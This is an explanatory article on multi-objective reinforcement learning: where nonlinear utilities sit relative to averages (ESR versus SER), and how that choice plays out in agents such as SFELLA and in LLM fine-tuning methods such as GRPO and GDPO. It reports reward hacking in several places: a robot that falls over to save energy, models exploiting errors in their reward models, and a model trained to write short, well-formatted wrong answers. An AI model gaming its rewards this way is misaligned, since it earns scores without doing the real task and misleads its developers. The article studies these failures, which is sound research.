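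Mertens and colleagues combined the timescales by multiplying the daily, monthly and long-run utilities, then used an evolutionary method to search for a policy with a high product. They intended the multiplication to work like a logical "and", requiring a policy to do well on all three. Instead, the resulting policy put worker 3 on the most toxic task even more often than the SER agent had. They suggest that the agent may have maximised one or two of the utilities and neglected the rest, and that the task may be too hard for any schedule to keep everyone safe.

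Another, simpler explanation is that each of the three utilities is a sum over the workers, so a policy that abandons worker 3 can still get about two-thirds of the maximum on every timescale. Multiplying the three utilities together only protects against neglecting a timescale. To protect against neglecting a worker, the designer would have to change how the utility function combines the workers, for instance by using the utility of the worst-off worker.

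## How are agents trained under each order, and how do they behave?

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It defines the value of a state s as the most reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. Leaving out discounting, this is

V(s) = max E[r + V(s′)],

where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the available actions. The equation lets an agent solve a long task one decision at a time. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate of each action's future reward in each state, called a Q value, and corrects it a little after every step.

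The equation covers only the reward still to come in the current run. With a nonlinear utility function, an ESR agent must also take into account the reward it has already received in that run, and an SER agent must also take into account what happens in its other runs.

### Why an ESR agent has to remember its rewards

The cook who gathers fish and firewood illustrates the problem. In Roijers and colleagues' example, each step at the river has a 10% chance of yielding a fish, and each step in the woods has a 90% chance of yielding a unit of wood. Walking between the two takes one step. Suppose the cook is at the river with five steps left.

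- With two fish already caught, the cook should leave at once and gather wood for four steps. This gives 1.65 grilled fish on average.
- With no fish, the cook should fish for up to two more steps, leaving as soon as one bites. This gives 0.17 grilled fish on average.

The place and the time are the same in both cases, so an agent that stores one value and one best action for each state will get at least one of them wrong. It can't correct the mistake by adding on the utility it has earned so far, because two raw fish and no wood have a utility of zero. Adding this to the best the agent could do from scratch in five steps gives 0 + 0.17, far below the true value of 1.65. If R⁻ is the reward so far and R⁺ is the reward to come, then in general

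max E[u(R⁻ + R⁺)] ≠ u(R⁻) + max E[u(R⁺)].

With a weighted sum the two sides are equal, which is why ordinary agents can forget the past.

The standard solution is to include the accumulated reward in the state, so that "at the river with two fish" and "at the river with no fish" are different states with different values. Peng, Pauwels and Baier (2025) explain in *Multi-Objective Utility Actor Critic with Utility Critic for Nonlinear Utility Function* that this turns ESR back into ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward. The agent gets no reward until the run ends, when it gets u applied to its total reward, and the Bellman equation holds again.

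A reward that comes only at the end is hard to learn from, because the agent can't easily tell which of its actions earned it. Kim and colleagues instead pay the agent at each step for the change in utility:

u(R⁻ + r) − u(R⁻).

A cook with one fish and one unit of wood would get a reward of 1 for the next unit of wood, which completes a meal, and nothing for another fish. The rewards add up to the utility of the whole run.

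The drawback is the number of states. If each of two objectives can total any whole number from 0 to 100, each original state becomes 101² = 10,201 states. With four objectives, each becomes more than 100 million. Agents therefore usually need a neural network that can generalise from the totals they have seen to those they haven't.

### Expected Utility Policy Gradient

The first learning method designed for ESR, Expected Utility Policy Gradient (EUPG), avoids the Bellman equation altogether. It belongs to a family of methods called policy gradient, which adjust the policy directly instead of first estimating the value of each action. The policy is a neural network that takes in the state, the time and the accumulated reward, and outputs a probability for each action. Roijers and colleagues train it as follows:

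1. The agent completes a run with its current policy and records the states, actions and reward vectors.
2. For each step, it separates the reward received before that step, R⁻, from the reward received from then on, R⁺.
3. It adds the two together and applies u to the sum.
4. It changes the network so as to reduce the loss −Σ u(R⁻ + R⁺) log π(a | s, R⁻, t), where π is the probability that the policy gave to the action taken. This pushes up the probability of each action in proportion to the utility of the run it belonged to.
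5. It discards the run and starts a new one, because the old returns don't describe the new policy.

An ordinary policy gradient method would use only the future reward in step 3, and its network wouldn't see R⁻. To test whether both changes matter, Roijers and colleagues trained four versions of the agent, with and without each change, and averaged 16 runs of each.

On the cook's task, agents that could see their accumulated reward did much better than those that couldn't. Including past rewards in the utility mattered less. The agent that saw its accumulated reward but applied u only to future rewards learned slightly faster at first. It then levelled off, and the full method slowly overtook it.

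The second task, a randomly generated environment with 100 states, eight actions and four objectives, gave the opposite results. Including past rewards in the utility was essential, but letting the agent see them made little difference to the final score and slightly slowed learning. Roijers and colleagues suggest that memory matters less here because the rewards are so random and every state is always reachable from every other.

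The utility function in this task was v₁ + v₂² + v₃² + 0.1v₄. The squares make it convex, so EUPG trained the agent to be risk-seeking in the second and third objectives.

### Distributions and tree search

In EUPG's loss, R⁻ + R⁺ is the return of the whole run, so it's the same at every step. A terrible action in a lucky run therefore gets as much credit as the good actions around it. This averages out over many runs, but it makes learning slow and noisy.

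An agent can do better if it can predict how a run is likely to end. For ESR, predicting the average return isn't enough, because the average can't distinguish a sure (5, 5) from a coin flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9). One solution is to predict the whole distribution of returns. Peng and colleagues describe one such method, MOCAC, which divides the possible return vectors into a grid, estimates the probability of each cell, and averages the utilities. With 11 levels per objective, the grid grows from 121 cells for two objectives to 14,641 for four.

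Their own method, MOUAC, predicts only the expected final utility, given the state and the accumulated reward. It reinforces an action if the predictions for the rest of the run are, on average, higher than the prediction before the action. MOUAC outperformed both EUPG and MOCAC on the cook's task and on LadderWorld. In LadderWorld, an agent moves along two parallel rails that each give reward for a different objective, and its utility is the lower of the two totals. A single prediction works because the utility function is fixed in advance. If the user later changed the function, the agent would need to learn its predictions again, whereas an agent that had learned a distribution of returns could score it with the new function.

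An agent with a simulator can also plan while it acts. In Monte Carlo tree search, it builds a tree of possible actions, simulates random continuations from the tree's leaves, and uses the results to decide which branches to explore further. Hayes and colleagues adapted this to ESR by adding the reward received so far to the result of each simulated continuation before applying u. In a second version, the agent keeps many slightly different estimates of each branch's expected utility. Each new result updates a random subset of these estimates, so they vary most for branches the agent has rarely tried, and the agent uses this variation to guide its exploration. Both versions outperformed earlier ESR methods.

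### Why SER is hard in a different way

An SER agent doesn't need to convert each run into a utility. But it can't evaluate an action from one run, because the action's value depends on how it changes the policy's averages, and these also depend on what the policy does everywhere else.

With a smooth utility function, calculus makes the connection precise. A small change in policy that moves the two averages by Δ₁ and Δ₂ changes the SER score by about

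u₁Δ₁ + u₂Δ₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the slopes of u at the current averages. For small changes, then, an SER agent behaves like an agent that maximises a weighted sum, with weights that shift as its policy changes. With the sum of logs and averages of (8, 2), the weights are 1/8 and 1/2, so reward on the neglected objective counts four times as much. At (5, 5) the weights are equal, which is why the two extreme actions in the three-action task tie and the best policy can mix them.

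Q-learning doesn't keep track of the policy's overall averages, so it can go wrong. In *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) studied how often this happens in a small task, Space Traders. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley had first identified the problem in the same task in 2022. In the task, a ship carries cargo from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg, it can take a slow, safe route, a direct route that succeeds 90% of the time, or an instant teleporter that succeeds 85% of the time. The agent has to minimise its average time while completing at least 88% of its trips. SER suits this goal because a single trip can't be 88% successful.

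Three of the nine deterministic policies meet the target:

| Out, then back | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe | 100% | 22 |
| Safe, direct | 90% | 19.9 |
| Direct, safe | 90% | **14.5** |

The best policy takes the direct route out and the safe route back. But at planet B, a Q-learning agent prefers the direct route home, because it is faster and its 90% success rate is above the target. The agent doesn't account for ships that may never have reached B. It then has to take the safe route out, because two direct legs would succeed only 81% of the time. The resulting policy takes over a third longer than necessary.

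Ding and colleagues trained a standard multi-objective Q-learning agent 20 times, for 20,000 episodes each, and it found the best policy only once. They then gradually reduced the learning rate, which controls how far each new result moves the estimates, so that the estimates would settle. This removed noise that had caused some of the variety in the first experiment, but the agent then chose "safe, direct" all 20 times and never found the best policy.

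The first of three remedies tried was a penalty of −1 whenever the ship was lost. With this penalty, the agent's running record of expected reward is slightly negative after a direct flight out, so the agent can tell that it has already used some of its allowance for risk. The second, called MOSS, estimates how often the agent reaches each state and how well the agent does in runs that don't reach that state. The third makes the agent commit to a complete policy before each run and learn the value of each policy as a whole.

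The table shows how many of 20 training runs ended with the best policy. The 2024 preprint by Ding, Vamplew and colleagues gives the full counts for a constant learning rate.

| Method | Constant learning rate | Decreasing learning rate | Decreasing rate, altered task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | 1 | 0 | not tested |
| Penalty for lost ships | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| MOSS | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| Choose a whole policy | 14 | 19 or 20 | 19 or 20 |

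The alterations were small. Adding a stop between the planets, which delayed the loss of the ship, was enough to make the penalty ineffective. For MOSS, Ding and colleagues swapped the travel times of the two legs, which made "safe, direct" the best policy, but MOSS kept choosing "direct, safe". Its statistics included the agent's exploratory moves, so planet B seemed harder to reach than it was. Only choosing among whole policies worked reliably, and this is impractical for larger tasks. With three actions per state, two states give nine policies and 20 states give about 3.5 billion.

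The hard target also makes estimation errors more harmful. With a weighted sum, a small error can only make the agent confuse actions with similar scores, so it loses little by choosing the wrong one. But when there is a target, an error of a few percentage points can make an unacceptable policy look like the best one. During one training run, a streak of lucky trips raised the estimated success rate of "direct, direct" above 88%, and the agent temporarily ranked it first.

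These counts show that Q-learning can consistently miss the best SER policy even when the task has only two decisions. They come from one tiny environment and one utility function, so they don't indicate how often this happens in general. Ding and colleagues recommend policy gradient methods for future work because these adjust the policy as a whole. Such methods would need a smooth utility function, since a hard target makes utility flat on either side of the step, leaving no gradient to follow.

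### One method for both orders

Kim and colleagues developed a method, AETDICE, that can train an agent under either order. It maximises

h(E[f(G)]),

where f transforms the return of each run and h combines the resulting averages. If f does nothing, this is SER with h as the utility function. If h simply adds up the averages, it is ESR.

AETDICE learns only from a fixed set of recorded runs. It first deals with the ESR problem by adding the accumulated reward and the time to every recorded state, and replacing each reward with the change in f that it caused. To deal with the SER problem, it optimises how often a policy would visit each state and take each action there. The averages are weighted sums of these frequencies, so if h is concave, finding the best frequencies is a convex optimisation problem, in which any local optimum is also a global one. A penalty keeps the frequencies close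 to those in the data. The agent then learns to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that the best policy would take more often.

The same method trains both agents, so differences in their behavior are easier to attribute to the order than in the toxic-tasks experiment, where each order had its own algorithm. In a taxi task with two groups of passengers in distant parts of a grid, the ESR agent served both groups in every episode, while the SER agent served only the first group in some episodes and only the second in others. Halfway through one episode, when both agents had served the first group three times, the ESR agent switched to the second group and the SER agent kept serving the first.

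In a maze task, the agent collects reward by staying near goals that are far apart. The ESR and SER scores below use sums of logs.

| Maze | Trained for | ESR score | SER score | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals | ESR | 6.67 | 8.73 | 165 |
| Two goals | SER | 4.06 | 9.74 | 284 |
| Three goals | ESR | 6.79 | 10.15 | 86 |
| Three goals | SER | −0.19 | 12.81 | 214 |

Each agent does better on the score it was trained for. With three goals, the ESR agent visits all of them in each episode and spends so much time travelling that it collects 60% less in total than the SER agent, which tends to pick one goal and stay there. A user who can pool the results of many runs would be much better off with the SER agent, but a user who needs something from every goal in every run would get very little from it.

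Kim and colleagues adapted a simpler ESR method from existing work, and it scored 7.20 in the three-goal maze, above AETDICE's 6.79. A designer who only wants ESR may therefore not need the more general AETDICE. The researchers also tested a compromise that applies a milder curve both before and after averaging. In the taxi task, the halfway setting had an ESR score of 0.19, much closer to the SER agent's 0.11 than to the ESR agent's 1.20.

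AETDICE can also use convex functions. A simulated four-legged robot earned reward for moving in two perpendicular directions. With equal weights on the two, it walked diagonally. With an exponential f, it moved in the same single direction every time. When Kim and colleagues added a logarithmic h, it took one direction in 67% of episodes and the other in 33%. The convex f would make an agent risk-seeking if it faced gambles, but this robot can choose its direction without relying on luck, so here f mainly makes it specialise in one direction.

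In another experiment, the order affected what a safety rule could guarantee. A simulated walking robot that maximised a measure of speed relative to energy use often fell over, because ending the episode early saved energy. Kim and colleagues added a term that depends on a safety score for the robot's posture, and this largely stopped the falls. They describe the term as a penalty on individual runs that come near a safety threshold. But in their formula, it is

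log(E[safety score − threshold]),

with the logarithm outside the average. It therefore protects the average safety score, and a policy could satisfy it while some runs fall well below the threshold. To protect each run, the logarithm would have to go inside.

### Soft maximin agents

The same question arises for a family of agents designed with AI safety in mind. A maximin agent tries to raise whichever objective is doing worst, whatever this costs the others. A soft maximin agent gives the worst objective a high priority but still allows trade-offs. One such agent, SFELLA (split-function exponential-log loss aversion), passes each objective's value x through the function

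f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

and adds up the results. A gain of 3 on one objective is worth about 1.4, while a loss of 3 costs about 19. To make up for that loss, another objective would have to gain about 190 million.

SFELLA's designers compared it with a thresholded agent, which first tries to keep its side effects within a limit and only then pursues its task. They used four gridworlds, which are simple environments made of squares:

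- In Breakable Bottles, the agent delivers bottles along a corridor and may drop one if it carries two at once.
- Unbreakable Bottles is the same, except that the agent can pick up a dropped bottle.
- In Sokoban, a box blocks the way, and the quickest way past is to push it into a corner, where it gets stuck.
- In Doors, the agent can take a shortcut through doors that it ought to close behind it.

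The agent received one reward for completing the task quickly and another for avoiding side effects. The designers judged it by a third score, hidden from the agent, that deducted points for lasting damage, such as 50 points for each bottle left on the floor. In each of 100 trials, each agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then completed 100 test episodes.

The thresholded agent already performed perfectly after training, so SFELLA could improve only on its performance during training. The improvement was clearest in Breakable Bottles, where the thresholded agent sometimes stopped making progress for around 2,000 episodes because, while it was still exploring, every way of finishing the task seemed too likely to break something. SFELLA always gave the task some weight and kept learning. In Sokoban, the thresholded agent did better than SFELLA.

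The designers expected SFELLA to cope better with changes in the scale of the rewards, but the evidence was mixed. Across 16 settings with a rescaled side-effect reward, SFELLA beat the thresholded agent in five and lost in two. Scale seems to matter because f is almost a straight line near zero but much steeper for large losses. A loss of 0.1 becomes a penalty of about 0.105. If the reward is multiplied by 100, the same loss becomes 10 and the penalty grows to about 22,000, which is enough to rule out almost any action that causes the loss.

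In a separate experiment, agents had to balance food, drink and gold. The designers compared SFELLA with an earlier agent that uses an exponential curve for both gains and losses, so that further gains soon become almost worthless. When they made gold 16 times as rewarding per step as food, SFELLA spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it, compared with 40 for the earlier agent, and accepted slightly less food and drink.

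Is SFELLA risk-averse? Its function is concave, so it would be if it applied the function to outcomes. But in these experiments, it applies the function to Q values, which are already averages. It chooses the action with the highest

f(Q₁) + f(Q₂).

Suppose one action is certain to cause a loss of 1 on the side-effect objective, and another has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 10. Both have a Q value of −1, so SFELLA gives both a score of about −1.7 and is indifferent between them. If it applied f to the outcomes before averaging, the gamble would score about −2,200, and the agent would strongly avoid it. If the chance of the large loss were 9%, SFELLA would prefer the gamble.

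Calling SFELLA "loss-averse" is fair if it means that the agent strongly avoids a low average on any objective. Calling it "risk-averse" is misleading, because the agent doesn't respond to spread around those averages. The LessWrong commenter was describing this difference when they said that transforming rewards is more risk-averse than transforming Q values.

SFELLA isn't a standard SER agent either. It applies f to the averages expected from the current state, not to the averages of the whole policy, and it doesn't randomise except to explore. In the three-action task, it would choose the balanced (4, 4), as an ESR agent with a sum of logs does. But like Welfare Q-Learning, it ignores the spread of outcomes in the environment's gambles, so a test where only the agent's own choices cause variation could make it look more cautious than it is.

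## Where do the averages sit when a language model is fine-tuned?

A language model writes its response to a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To fine-tune the model on human preferences, developers show people pairs of responses, ask which they prefer, and train a reward model to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher scores. Developers often use several scores at once, such as scores for correctness, format and length. Some come from reward models and others from simple programs, such as one that checks an answer against the correct answer.

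Reward models make mistakes, and a language model trained too hard on one will learn to exploit them. Developers limit this with a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before this stage of training. The objective is

maximise E_x[ E_y[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ],

where x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy π gives to it, and r is the score. The KL term is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy favors responses that the reference model would rarely give.

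The number β sets how heavily the fine-tuned model is penalized for moving away from the reference model. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, illustrate its effect with a request for help making a fake credit card. The reference model gave instructions, and the fine-tuned model advised against it. When they approximated a penalty one-tenth as large, the model still refused, but its text had started to become incoherent.

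### Four averages

The objective contains an average over prompts and an average over the responses the model might give to each prompt. Because developers are uncertain whether the reward model is right, the score r may itself be an average over several plausible scores. It may also average the preferences of many people. A nonlinear rule can go inside or outside each of these averages, so there are more than two options for where to apply it.

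Suppose a model can answer any prompt in three ways, which score (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) on two objectives, like the actions in the three-action task. The utility function is again the sum of logs. The table shows how three policies score when the developer applies the function to each response's scores, to the average scores for each prompt, or to the average scores across all prompts.

| Policy | Each response | Each prompt's average | Overall average |
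|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) on every prompt | 2.77 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| (9, 1) on half the prompts, (1, 9) on the rest | 2.20 | 2.20 | 3.22 |
| Coin flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9) on every prompt | 2.20 | 3.22 | 3.22 |

The left column is ESR and the right column is SER. The middle column is SER within a prompt but not between prompts, so it gives a high score only to the policy that mixes its answers to the same prompt. The difference matters if one objective is safety, because when the rule is applied after averaging over prompts, a model could make up for dangerous answers about explosives with perfectly safe answers about cooking.

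The average over reward-model uncertainty works in a similar way. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over scores. The ordinary objective is linear in the score, so only the distribution's average matters. Applying a concave function to each score before averaging ranks a response with an uncertain score below one with the same average and no uncertainty. This is one reason developers train ensembles of reward models.

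A single reward model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons blends their preferences, and a rule applied afterwards can't separate them. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) keeps a separate reward for each group, such as the people of one country, and combines the groups' rewards for each response. It also gives more weight to groups whose rewards have been low on average over past training steps, so its rule is partly inside the average over responses and partly outside it.

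### Why ESR is easy here

The ESR agents in earlier examples had to remember what they had already received, because the value of the next fish depended on the wood. A language model that writes one response doesn't need to do this. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of training as a decision problem with a single step, in which the model gives its whole response, receives a score, and the run ends. The developer can calculate u(r₁, r₂) for the finished response and use it as an ordinary reward in any standard algorithm.

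SER is harder because no single response has an SER score. The developer has to estimate the average of each reward over many responses, and a small sample gives a biased estimate. Suppose the model is equally likely to produce rewards of (9, 1) and (1, 9), and the developer averages four responses before applying the sum of logs. The expected result is about 3.00, which is the score for four runs, while the true SER score, for infinitely many runs, is 3.22. If the rule applies to the overall average, the developer can pool responses to different prompts, which makes the estimate much better. If it applies to each prompt separately, every prompt needs its own large sample.

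### When is there any risk?

With one prompt, known rewards and no KL penalty, ESR involves no risk. Each response has a fixed utility, so the best policy is to always give the response with the highest utility. The product, its square root and the sum of logs are all highest for the same response, although they lead to three different attitudes to risk when the outcomes are gambles. Calling one of these models "risk-averse" would be meaningless because none of its responses is a gamble.

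Adding more prompts doesn't change this if the model can learn the best response to each. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, make the same point for answers that are either right or wrong. A sufficiently flexible model should always answer correctly, whatever increasing function of its success rate the developer maximises. The choice of function can still matter in practice, because it affects how training proceeds and which prompts the model does poorly on if it can't do well on all of them.

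The KL penalty gives curvature a different role. For one prompt, define a new distribution that reweights the reference model:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(u(y)/β) / Z,

where u(y) is the response's utility and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective and rearranging gives

E[u] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π matches π*, so π* is the best policy. It gives more probability to good responses but doesn't rule out the others.

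The curve now determines how strongly the model favors good responses. Some of this is due to scale, since doubling u has the same effect as halving β. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give responses that score (1, 1), (5, 5) and (9, 9). We can remove the effect of scale by choosing β for each utility function so that the best response ends up 81 times as likely as the worst.

| Utility function | β | (1, 1) | (5, 5) | (9, 9) |
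|---|---|---|---|---|
| log x + log y | 1 | 0.9% | 23.4% | 75.7% |
| √(x·y) | 1.8 | 1.1% | 9.9% | 89.0% |
| x·y | 18.2 | 1.2% | 4.4% | 94.5% |

The middle response is 73% of the way from the worst utility to the best with the logs, so the model gains little by avoiding it, but only 30% of the way with the product. A concave function therefore mainly moves the model away from bad responses, and a convex one pushes it towards the very best. The scores are all certain, even though these effects resemble caution and boldness. The only randomness comes from the model's own sampling, and the penalty encourages it.

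### Tools bring the gambles back

Many language models now work as agents that search the web, run code and talk to users over many steps. Their environments can be random, since a website may be down or a user may change their mind. Suppose a coding agent can fix a bug with a small patch that always scores (5, 5), or switch to a new library that is equally likely to work and score (9, 9) or fail and score (1, 1). As in the earlier choice between the same scores, an ESR agent chooses the patch if it combines the scores by adding their logs, and the new library if it multiplies them.

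An agent like this also needs to keep track of its rewards. Its transcript may be enough, if it shows how well the agent has done on each objective so far.

A task can have many steps without being random. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that each action has one fixed effect, and gives the example of a text game in which the agent types commands such as "go south". But the agent sees only part of the game's world, so if it doesn't know what lies to the south, it still can't be sure what will happen when it goes there.

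### Standardising before or after adding

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a popular algorithm for training language models. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and the algorithm standardises their scores by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Each response's standardised score is called its advantage. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

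Developers using GRPO with several rewards usually add the rewards up and standardise the total. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue for standardising each reward before adding them. GDPO then rescales the totals across the whole training batch to keep their size stable.

The main example in the GDPO paper has two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. Suppose the worse response earns neither reward and the better one earns one. The totals are 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the better response earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2. The deviations from the average and the standard deviation both double, so GRPO gives the same advantages. Before its final rescaling, GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second.

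The order can also change which response comes out on top. Suppose accuracy is worth 0 or 1 and readability is worth 0 to 10:

| Response | Accuracy | Readability | Add, then standardise | Standardise, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 0.41 | **1.37** |
| B | 0 | 6 | **0.73** | 0.30 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −1.14 | −1.67 |

Adding first favours the inaccurate response B because readability has the larger scale. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025), which standardised each reward separately before GDPO did, gives an example. It trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. On one sentence, a model trained with GRPO wrote simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. A judge model preferred this model's translations to the untrained model's only 36% of the time, compared with 69% for the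 model trained with separately standardised rewards.

But standardising first can also magnify differences that don't matter. Suppose a correct response scores 0.70 for length and a wrong one scores 0.71. With only two responses, standardising gives the correct one 0.71 for correctness and −0.71 for length, and the wrong one the reverse. Both totals are zero, so the model learns nothing from the correct answer.

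### Is this the same as ESR and SER?

This question concerns the order of scaling, not the order of combining and averaging. Both methods add the rewards with fixed weights, and ESR and SER agree for a weighted sum. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the standard deviations stay fixed, GDPO still follows a weighted sum for each prompt, in which each reward's weight is the developer's weight divided by that reward's standard deviation.

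There is a connection, however, because the standard deviations change as the model learns. Davis and Recht show that with a single right-or-wrong reward and large groups, GRPO in effect maximises the average over prompts of

2 arcsin √p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of a correct answer to prompt x. This is a nonlinear function outside the average over responses and inside the average over prompts, as in the middle column of the earlier table. Its slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so an extra percentage point of success counts about five times as much on a prompt the model gets right 1% of the time as on one it gets right half the time. It counts just as much at 99%. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer this function to the plain success rate.

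Applying their calculation to each reward separately gives a similar formula for GDPO before its final rescaling, which is a weighted sum of these arcsines, one per reward. This is a kind of SER, but it doesn't favor balance. Suppose every response earns exactly one of two equally weighted rewards. An SER agent whose utility is a sum of logs would earn each reward half the time. Under GDPO, the two standardised rewards are opposites and cancel, so training doesn't favor an even mixture over any other. Liu and colleagues cite such a group, with rewards of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) for three responses, as one where GDPO keeps a signal that GRPO loses. Each reward has non-zero advantages, but the two advantages for each response add up to zero.

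### Which order works better?

Liu and colleagues found that GDPO did better than GRPO on most of their tests of tool use, mathematics and coding. Later comparisons were closer. The table gives accuracy on problems outside the training set.

| Experiment | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: tool use, 1.5 billion parameters | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Liu and colleagues: competition mathematics, 1.5 billion | 23.1% | 29.4% |
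| Hu and colleagues: coding, 0.5 billion | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| Hu and colleagues: coding, 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% |
| Olaleye and colleagues: tool use, two rewards | 47.9% | 47.4% |
| Olaleye and colleagues: tool use, three rewards | 39.7% | 44.6% |
| Olaleye and colleagues: tool use, four rewards | 51.9% | 51.6% |

GDPO's largest gain over GRPO was in mathematics, where both methods left the model below the 29.8% it scored before training, but GDPO lowered the score less. The training also rewarded the model for short answers. In the three-reward experiment, GRPO's results varied far more between training runs than GDPO's did, so its low average may reflect a few bad runs.

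*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also gives a reason to doubt that GDPO's advantage comes from keeping the rewards apart. GRPO adds the rewards and divides by the standard deviation of the total, which is calculated from the covariances between the rewards. Its updates are therefore smaller when the rewards rise and fall together, and a reward with a large scale dominates the calculation. CorrGRPO also adds the rewards first, but it divides by a number based on correlations instead of covariances. It had a higher average coding score than both GRPO and GDPO at all four model sizes.

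Olaleye and colleagues went further than GDPO by removing the correlations between rewards before adding them. This can backfire when two rewards measure nearly the same thing. In a mathematics task, the correlation between the accuracy and format rewards was about 0.98, and their method in effect put a negative weight on format. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training while accuracy kept rising.

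Neither order of scaling fixes a more basic problem with weighted sums, which is that easy rewards can make up for hard ones. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with GRPO on equal rewards for accuracy, format and length. Within five training steps, the average total rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn two of the three rewards. Liu and colleagues saw a milder version with both methods. Their models quickly learned to keep answers short and became less accurate for a while.

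Their solution was to give the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, this raised a larger model's score in competition mathematics from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The training logs in *What Broke & Why* (2026) support the same approach, since none of four GDPO variants did better than a single score that made the other rewards depend on correctness. This wasn't a clean test of GDPO, because one variant was unstable and another ran out of memory. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) standardises the main and secondary rewards separately, but combines them so that the secondary reward can't lift a response that scores badly on the main reward above one that scores well on it.

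When brevity counts only for correct answers, the developer scores each response with a nonlinear rule instead of a weighted sum of correctness and brevity, which makes the objective ESR.

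## What happens when different objectives are combined nonlinearly in each response?

A weighted sum lets a response make up for a very bad score on one objective with a very good score on another. If helpfulness and safety count equally, a response that scores 9 for helpfulness and −5 for safety gets a total of 4, the same as a response that scores 2 on both. The developer can give safety more weight, but if helpfulness scores have no upper limit, a high enough one will still outweigh any safety failure.

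One remedy is to combine each response's scores with a nonlinear rule, then train the model to raise the average result. This approach is called expected scalarised returns (ESR).

### The log-sigmoid transform

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) proposed an early rule of this kind in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. In the usual reward model, the probability that a person would prefer one response to another is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the first response's score minus the second's.

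Wang and colleagues choose a reference response that would be good enough, such as a polite refusal in the case of harmlessness. They call a response good if a person would prefer it to the reference, and its utility is the logarithm of the probability that it is good. With several objectives, they add the logarithms:

u = Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ − cᵢ),

where rᵢ is the response's score on objective i and cᵢ is the reference's score.

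Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two objectives, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Measured from the references, the raw scores add up to about 4.4 for both responses, so a plain sum doesn't distinguish them. The transformed scores add up to −0.21 for the balanced response and −0.81 for the other. If the KL penalty has a weight of 1, training on these totals multiplies the balanced response's probability relative to the other's by about 1.8.

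The transform is almost a straight line well below the reference and flattens quickly above it, so raising a response's chance of being good from 99% to 99.9% adds almost nothing to its utility. With raw scores, the same improvement would make the response about ten times as likely relative to the other response, even though a reward model probably can't tell two responses this good apart.

Wang and colleagues tested the transform on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using public data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared it with weighted sums of the raw scores, trying nine weights and keeping the best. They counted a response as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both objectives.

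Wang and colleagues used the scores in two ways. In best-of-k sampling, the model writes k responses (up to 191) and returns the one with the highest combined score. They also trained the model on the scores using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The transform won more often than the weighted sum with both methods. Its lead was largest in reinforcement learning with a weak penalty, where the model trained on raw scores had started to exploit mistakes in the reward models. The transform also led in best-of-k and under a strong penalty, where this happens little, so they attribute that part of the gain to better balance between the two scores. A response's two scores were often similar with the transform, while one was often much higher than the other with the weighted sum.

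### Does the sum mean "good in every respect"?

If people's judgments of a given response on different objectives are independent, the chance that the response is good on every objective is the product of the individual probabilities. Wang and colleagues interpret the sum as the logarithm of this chance. The individual reward models contain no information about whether the judgments are independent. If a response has a 90% chance of being good on each of five objectives, the product is 59%, but the true chance that it is good on all five could be anything from 50% to 90%.

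The sum ranks individual responses by their chance of being good in every respect, but training averages the logarithms of these chances. Suppose one policy always gives a response with a 0.5 chance, while another is equally likely to give a response with a 0.9 or a 0.2 chance. The second policy has the higher average chance (0.55 versus 0.5), but training favors the first because its average logarithm is higher (about −0.69 versus −0.86).

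| | Always 0.5 | 0.9 or 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
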